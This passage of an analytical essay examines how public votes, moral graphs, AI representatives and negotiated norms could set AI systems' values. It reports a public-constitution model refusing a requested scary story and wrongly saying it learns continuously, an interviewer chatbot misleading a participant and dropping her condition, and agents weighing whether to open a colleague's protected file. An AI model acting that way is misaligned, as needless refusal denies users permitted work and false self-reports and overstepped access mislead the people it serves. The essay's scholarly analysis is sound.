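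The screening questions excluded people who had not thought about AI, because pilot studies without such questions drew off-topic and nonsensical submissions. Huang and colleagues did not expect this to bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than having both read and talked about AI, and AI also affects people who have done neither.

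The seed statements also helped people understand the task. In pilots without them, people were often confused and proposed rules outside the scope of the exercise, which suggests that many had no settled preferences about a chatbot's rules. Anthropic thinks the 21 examples made little difference to the outcome, because mainly the earliest voters saw them. That is plausible for any particular statement, but the examples also showed everyone that a rule should be one short, general sentence that stands alone.

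Some of the moderators' decisions were easy, but others changed what people could vote on. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. They also removed hateful statements, much as philosophers have proposed filtering out malicious preferences, so preferences alone did not decide what could enter the constitution.

Votes can rank the statements but cannot determine how many to accept. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had the same number, to keep the training similar. That is a sensible technical reason, but it is unrelated to what the voters wanted. Slightly fewer than half of the statements passed, and the median score was 0.70.

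Merging duplicate statements required a judgement about how much each idea should count, because an idea repeated in several statements has more influence during training. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that the team was unsure it had made the right choice. The team could not settle this from the votes, because people had not said how important each principle was to them.

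Nobody voted on the merged principles either. For example, the researchers turned three statements about kindness into a principle favouring the response that is "most kind, honest, objective, and helpful". If 85 per cent of people accept each of three statements, as few as 55 per cent may accept all three.

### When accepted principles contradict one another

Voters did not have to rank the principles, so the method does not require them to have ordered preferences. But voting on each statement separately can produce a set of principles that nobody could consistently hold, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. In this example, three people vote on two rules for a chatbot and one factual claim.

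| | It should answer every question truthfully | It should never upset a user | Some truthful answers upset users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each voter's answers are consistent. Voter 1 thinks the truth never upsets anyone, voter 2 would accept upsetting people, and voter 3 would sometimes withhold the truth. But the majority's three answers are inconsistent, because a chatbot that always answers truthfully will sometimes upset a user. If the group votes on only two of the statements and infers the third, whoever chooses those two decides the outcome.

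Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules share this problem with majority voting. If people may hold any consistent combination of views on logically connected statements, no rule can treat all voters alike, decide every statement by the same method using only the votes on that statement, and always reach a complete and consistent set of verdicts. As in Arrow's theorem, the problem comes from considering each question in isolation.

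A high cut-off helps. Anyone with consistent views must reject at least one of the three statements in the table, so their average support cannot exceed two-thirds, and they cannot all win more than that. In general, if m statements contradict one another only when taken all together, their average support in each group is at most (m − 1)/m. With two groups, at least one of the statements must then have a GAC of no more than

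((m − 1)/m)².

This is 0.694 for six statements and 0.735 for seven. With a cut-off of 0.723, a contradiction would need at least seven statements, assuming that every voter is consistent and votes on all of them. Real participants voted on only a fraction of the list, so the guarantee did not strictly hold.

A drawback of a high cut-off is that the constitution may leave divisive questions unanswered. One statement was that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the public constitution left them out.

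More often, two principles are logically compatible but conflict in a particular conversation. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes one principle favouring the "least scary" response and another favouring the most helpful one. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the standard model wrote one. People who agreed that a chatbot should not be scary may have been thinking of threats rather than ghost stories.

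The researchers also asked both models whether they could learn new things. The public model replied that it was designed to learn continuously, in line with a principle about learning from mistakes and improving. The standard model said, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its original training and did not change with experience. The public constitution also has a principle favouring the most truthful response, but the voters had not said which should come first. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and admit that these decisions need much more human input.

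### Are the principles too vague to apply?

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) complain that the process found agreement on "arbitrary comments", including "The AI should be fun". They doubt that everyone who votes for such a sentence has the same value in mind. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) repeat the example and say such principles are impossible to apply meaningfully across contexts.

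"Fun" is a poor example, because none of the 75 principles requires the AI to be fun. Klingefjord and colleagues also list "The AI should not give advice", which Huang and colleagues say they left out because too few people agreed with it. But the complaint about vagueness is fair, because the accepted principles favour the response with "the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable", which are at least as vague as "fun".

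Even a more sensible principle can leave the important decision open. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A model trained to be helpful could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without answering the questions. The people who voted for helpfulness did not choose between these responses. The grader's judgement determines the choice during training, and that judgement depends on how the company trained the grader.

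A defender can say that a capable model will understand vague words in context, much as people do. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that this could work, but point out that nobody would then know which values the model was applying. They propose interviewing people about specific situations instead. Huang and colleagues suggest smaller changes, such as showing voters examples of a model's behaviour or asking them to judge particular cases.

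Vagueness also makes the high level of agreement hard to interpret. The median statement was about as divisive as one that 87.5 per cent of voters support and 12.5 per cent oppose. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign of common ground that could cross party lines. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that "AI should be honest" may get a different level of support from "AI should not deceive users". Asking voters about both versions would be an easy way to test how settled their views are.

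### Representatives that argue on people's behalf

Participants in the 2023 experiment voted on one another's statements but did not discuss them, so nobody had to defend a view to others, as Elster thought citizens should. AI can help organise such a discussion. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, writes a group statement from people's opinions and revises it in response to their criticisms. According to *Agora* (2026), participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators, finding them clearer, more informative and more impartial. Tessler and his colleagues also found that participants' views tended to converge.

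People still have to take part in such a discussion themselves, whereas *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 746 Americans. Each participant divided a budget among four AI safety priorities using three methods, each on a different topic.

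- Direct discussion: the participant discussed the budget with four AI agents that played other people.
- AI representative: an agent interviewed the participant and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents.
- Single AI: one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any discussion.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the AI representative and 6.1 for the single AI, so the representative closed a little over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. It closed 68 per cent of the gap on a longer satisfaction questionnaire and 82 per cent for fairness, where the remaining difference from direct discussion was not statistically significant.

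These results are encouraging for representation by AI, but participants never discussed the budget with other humans. When asked to compare an AI representative with such a discussion, they were evenly split. Some felt their agent gave in too easily, and one said it had been "steamrolled".

Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after using a representative. This suggests that people reconsider more when they take part themselves, though the difference is small. It is unclear how much of the overall change was real, because no group simply divided the same budget twice, and people often give inconsistent answers even without discussion.

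The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people. An agent got a budget closer to its client's wishes if the client told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. It also did better if it spoke later or stated its client's preferred numbers. Telling the agent to exaggerate those numbers helped less than having it state them honestly. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least. People with better agents could therefore have more say, even if everyone's agent gets the same number of turns.

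Anthis and colleagues first had agents write policies in words, but the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity and the simulated people were readily satisfied. The researchers chose budgets instead to force disagreement, because more money for one priority meant less for another. Part of the consensus in the 2023 experiment may have a similar explanation, since nobody had to give anything up to agree that a chatbot should be kind.

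### What companies do with public input

In 2024 Anthropic used the public's input from the 2023 vote to add a principle about accessibility for people with disabilities to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models.

Anthropic chose whom to consult on its constitution of January 2026, so the process was expert review rather than a public vote. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out in detail the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. They name several Claude models among their co-authors and thank colleagues and external reviewers for their contributions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted fifteen external reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy.

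Companies still ask the public for its views. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* describes a forum in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States gave their views on chatbots before and after deliberating. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. For independent experts, the figure was 43 per cent.

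OpenAI has reported that public input affected its rules more directly. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes its models' intended behaviour. Most agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some parts where they did not. But OpenAI had written the document first and decided which disagreements justified a change.

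## Moral graphs and negotiated norms in place of preferences

When people vote on a chatbot's principles, the organisers still add up stated preferences. Some AI researchers think the more basic mistake is making an AI serve preferences, and they have proposed two alternatives. One asks people what they pay attention to when they make serious choices, and maps which considerations they judge wiser than others. In the other, the people affected by an AI system negotiate rules for the particular job it does.

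### The preferentist view

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the usual approach to alignment preferentist and break it down into four theses.

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and designers should build and judge AI systems by that standard.
- An AI aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as far as it can.
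- An AI aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

Researchers need not accept all four assumptions, but most methods rely on at least two. RLHF, for example, fits a single score to many people's choices and trains the model to increase that score.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's values do not always share a scale. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may find neither option better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $100 in the secure country ought to settle the choice, and it probably wouldn't. In that case, no pair of numbers can represent how the person values the two options. A single score works better for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept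 reward learning for such narrow tasks.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 to see how common such assumptions are. They judged that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87 per cent relied on maximising utility, and 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. The sample leans towards preference-based methods because they drew it from papers citing four well-known works on training models with human feedback. They also disagreed with one another on subtler questions, agreeing only 53 per cent of the time, for example, on whether a paper described values in their social setting.

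### What a ranking leaves out

Edelman and colleagues extend the criticism to markets and democratic institutions. Their examples of preference-based design include kidney exchanges, school choice and RLHF. They make three objections.

Preferences mix values with impulse and pressure. Someone who puts work ahead of family may be ambitious or afraid of what others will think, and their choices look the same either way. On a social media platform, a user's wish for company shows up as time spent scrolling, which the platform reports as daily active users and investors see as revenue. Economists have tried to "launder" preferences by removing the distorted ones, but someone has to decide which ones are distorted. The objection that preferences mix values with other motives is strongest against revealed preferences. A platform could ask users whether they wish they scrolled less, though their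 answers might also reflect what they think they ought to say.

A ranking also omits people's reasons. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation because open argument helps people find the truth, and another ranks moderation first because abuse threatens people's dignity and safety. Their rankings look like opposite tastes, though each side has an argument that the other could answer. In rankings alone, the abolition of slavery likewise looks like a change in what people happened to want. Ballots omit reasons too, but voters make up for this by arguing before they vote. The omission matters more when a machine has to extend people's answers to a case they never considered, because it could use their reasons to decide how.

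The last criticism is that preference models turn shared norms into private tastes. An economist can explain applause by giving each member of the audience a taste for clapping, or for being seen to clap. Edelman and colleagues concede that such models are technically possible, but object that clapping expresses thanks only because everyone treats it that way, which no individual's taste explains. Some people also vote because they ask what would happen if everyone stayed at home, rather than because they expect their own vote to matter. An AI agent that understood norms only as personal payoffs would have no reason to keep following a norm when the payoff for following it changed.

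Edelman and colleagues call their remedy thick models of value. A thick concept, such as honesty or cruelty, both describes and judges something, whereas calling an option "preferred" only ranks it above another. A thick model restricts what can count as a value or a norm. It might exclude mere means to an end, accept a norm only if some community practises it, test whether a value holds up across many people's situations, or require each new value to improve on an older one. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. The comparison slightly understates the restrictions, because their leading example rejects political slogans, which a grammar would allow.

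### An interview about abortion

Klingefjord and colleagues tested moral graph elicitation on 500 Americans in a trial funded by OpenAI. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* first reported the trial. The sample matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT: how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used, or what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do.

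The method follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that is not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects what the person cares about in the friendship.

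A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed each participant to find such criteria. One woman answered the abortion question by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion was murder. The chatbot asked about a hard decision of her own. She recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and said her faith had since matured. After several more questions about what she paid attention to, the chatbot wrote a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Under her card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs by attending to matters such as the actions that fit those beliefs and the consequences of abandoning them.

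She agreed with the card only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. She still said no. It then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

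The exchange shows how much power the interviewer has. The woman stated a condition twice, and the card omitted it. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, because the exercise was meant to combine the cards into guidance for a model that everyone might use.

Still, the interview can reveal agreement that a vote would miss. People who would answer "pro-life" and people who would answer "pro-choice" cannot both get their way. But a single answer from ChatGPT could follow two of the cards drawn from the interviews, one about helping the girl find people in her life with more experience and another about encouraging her to make her own choice.

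### How the graph picks winners

The cards do not indicate which value should guide a reply when several apply, so participants judge whether one value is wiser than another in a given context, such as advising someone in distress. Under this method, value A is wiser than value B if someone who learned to choose by A would no longer need B, because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances it against other concerns.

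GPT-4 writes a short story about a person who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. In one story, a parent who wanted to instil discipline realises that the aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to reach it. If a majority says yes, the graph gains an arrow from discipline to curiosity in that context. Participants saw encouraging curiosity and keeping a healthy family atmosphere as different goods, with no such relation between them.

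The winner is the card with the highest score under PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages. The algorithm models a reader who starts at a random card and usually follows an arrow to a wiser one, but sometimes jumps to a random card. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends there. Suppose people judge D wiser than A, B and C, and E wiser than D. From A, B, C or D, the reader follows the arrow 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps. From E, which has no arrow leading out, the reader always jumps.

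| Card | Cards it beats directly | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | None | 9.5% each |
| D | A, B and C | 33.6% |
| E | D | 38.0% |

D beats the most cards, but E wins because it beats D and so receives most of D's score. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to name the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals. They reject averages and popularity votes because these would select "the fat middle of wisdom". Referrals can lead to someone few people know.

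The graph is still an aggregation rule. A majority decides each arrow, so the arrows can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. The trial produced one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its arrows. They interpret cycles as signs of a conflict over power, which may call for separate models or an ordinary vote. But Condorcet's three voters had consistent rankings and no quarrel over power, so majority voting itself can also produce a cycle.

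PageRank does not satisfy Arrow's independence condition either. Suppose card X beats three cards that say nearly the same thing, card Q beats card P, and card Y beats Q. If the software counts the three similar cards separately, X scores 38 per cent more than Y. If it merges them, Y scores 39 per cent more than X, although nobody has changed their mind. In the trial, a language model decided which cards to merge. Afterwards, 95 per cent of participants said the merged version of their card represented them well. That is reassuring about individual cards, but it doesn't show how merging affects the winner.

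Klingefjord and colleagues reply that they collect information about how values relate to one another and when each applies, which social choice theorists usually do without. They cite Sen's view that the response to Arrow's theorem should be to use more information. They suggest that the information they collect might overcome some of the old impasses, but leave that argument for later work.

### What the trial found

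The process took a typical participant 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants reached a values card. The resulting graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented. Two further groups of 300 people instead used Polis, the website behind the 2023 vote on Claude's principles, and rated it lower on every legitimacy question the researchers considered relevant.

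A similar share, 89 per cent, thought their value had ended up in a fair position. They judged this by looking at their own card between two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. That is much easier to approve of than the whole graph, or the behaviour of a model trained on it. Klingefjord and colleagues also use the figure to support a stronger claim, that people whose value lost would endorse the winning value over their own.

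It is hard to tell whether the woman in the interview would have done so. Her card belonged to a religious branch of the graph, where the winner was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under this value, ChatGPT should consider the girl's personal relationship with her faith and the importance of her own conscience. Many Christians would see this as a deeper version of religious adherence, but others would see it as a rival doctrine because they think scripture has already answered the question and conscience should follow it.

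The stories are a bigger worry. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they admit they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. If GPT-4 tends to favour the same kind of value, participants who go along with its stories will produce a graph with few cycles, regardless of what they would have thought without them. Having GPT-4 also argue for the reverse of each change would be a useful test.

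Two other results can be read in more than one way. Participants picked cards written for a different question about as often as cards written for their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise, but it could also mean that many cards are vague enough to suit almost anything. "Informed Autonomy" rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. It was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, an experience the researchers count as a form of expertise. But it came up in only 22 per cent of their 60 conversations, and the others in this group gave 19 different values.

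Participants said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. The interview may have uncovered values they already had or helped to create new ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same doubt about preferences, since a system that satisfies them may have shaped them first.

### Negotiating norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a contractualist approach. Contractualist moral and political theories hold that a rule is justified if the people it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. For AI, this means people negotiate separate norms for each role a system plays. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. An assistant should help its user think through a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer, and should refuse to harm others on the user's behalf.

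People then need to agree on much less. Two passengers with opposite ideas of a good society may still both want the car to stop at red lights. They don't need a common scale for their gains and losses, and nobody has to trust one company to weigh everyone's interests impartially.

Negotiated norms can also go against what most people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, so a reward model trained on their answers would reward generating such stories. A contractualist could let the copyright holders reject such a model, because the burden falls on them and they have a reasonable claim to their work.

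Klingefjord and colleagues had ruled out bargaining as a way to align powerful models, because participants would have to tell one another which trade-offs they would accept, which limits how many can take part. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that AI systems could simulate the bargain instead. A system would follow existing rules for routine decisions, but when a case is unusual or the stakes are high, it would spend more effort working out what the affected people would agree to. For example, enforcing a town's ban on noise after 10 p.m. would protect nobody if every neighbour had accepted an invitation to a New Year's Eve party and was happy for it to run late.

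They tested this by giving language models 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule, such as opening a colleague's protected file when the colleague could not be reached. In half the cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protected. Models that simulated a bargain gave nearly all the expected answers but wrote the most text. Models that applied rules did well only in the other, easier half. Letting models choose between the two methods saved effort and kept accuracy fairly high. But the researchers wrote the cases and took the outcome of an ideal bargain as the correct answer, so the test measured whether models can follow contractualist reasoning, not whether its conclusions are right. An agent may also guess wrongly that an absent colleague would consent. To guess well, it needs to know what the colleague wants, so it still has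 to use preferences as evidence.

### When people do not agree

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several answers to disagreement. A simulated agreement can sometimes replace a real one. If a system hardly affects outsiders, the parties can each run their own version and lose only the benefits of sharing one. Disagreement is dangerous when one party's system harms others, because it could lead to conflict or exploitation. In those cases, they hope people will at least agree on minimal safety standards, and they point out that agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome would be even harder.

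Even a successful negotiation reflects what each side could do without one. Levine and colleagues measure an ideal agreement by the product of everyone's gains, a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. For two parties, the best deal x maximises

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are what each would get if they did not cooperate. Multiplying has an advantage over the sums in Harsanyi's theorem. If we double one party's utilities, every product doubles and the same deal wins, so there is no need to compare utilities between people. But the result depends heavily on the starting point.

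Suppose an AI company and a group of writers are negotiating over a model that imitates the writers' style. A deal would be worth 100 in total, and they can divide it however they like.

| What happens without a deal | Company gets | Writers get |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side gets anything | 50 | 50 |
| The company makes 60 from other books | 80 | 20 |
| The company makes 60 by copying the writers, who lose 20 | 90 | 10 |

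The writers do worst when the company can hurt them. Levine and colleagues require an agreement to be free of coercion, which might rule out the last row, but someone has to decide whether copying without permission is coercion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the bargaining might need to begin from a fair position, or each rule might have to be one that nobody could reasonably reject. They lean towards the second option and leave the details open. In both papers, the outcome depends on a prior view of what is fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also call for democratic bodies with real authority over AI systems, which would help the writers more than a better formula.

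Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferentism, but worry that people with bad values could negotiate bad norms, which would then seem legitimate because they were negotiated. Where bribery is normal, the parties might agree that an assistant should help arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan propose instead that every AI aim for competence within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no local agreement could remove. They defend these limits on the grounds that people say they want them in an AI when they think about it, even though the same people often reward flattery in the moment. Their proposal therefore also relies on stated preferences, and on a judgement about which preferences deserve priority.

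### The case for keeping preferences

These alternatives have barely been built. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. When Klingefjord and colleagues reported their trial, they had not trained a model on their graph and did not know whether users would like one. Levine and colleagues changed only the instructions they gave to existing models. RLHF, despite its faults, already turns people's choices into a working chatbot. IEAI (2026), a brief from an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, credits preference methods with letting developers assign values to options based on what people express, and connect those options to more abstract ideals.

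Preference methods also have a moral defence, which is that people's preferences count without anyone judging whether they are good enough. The woman who called abortion murder may have meant exactly that, and an interviewer who treats her statement as a slogan with some deeper value behind it has already taken a position on it. Under a preference method, she could compare two replies to the girl and choose the one she thought right, without justifying herself to a chatbot.

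Edelman and colleagues answer that this neutrality is illusory, because a researcher must choose among infinitely many possible comparisons, and choosing takes some idea of what people might value. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, a researcher has to know to ask about promises that have become hard to keep. Edelman and colleagues are right that the questions are never neutral, as the dispute over the oil-spill survey also showed. But people remain free to give any answer to the questions a researcher chooses, and telling them that their answer is not really a value takes away some of that freedom.

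Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would treat preferences as evidence of people's values, but not as the goal. That seems sensible for an assistant that serves one person, who can correct it when it reads too much into a choice. It is harder to do for a chatbot that serves everyone. The woman wanted the chatbot to support only Christians in their faith. A developer who counts that wish as stated lets her help decide what a Muslim user hears, but one who removes it overrules her.
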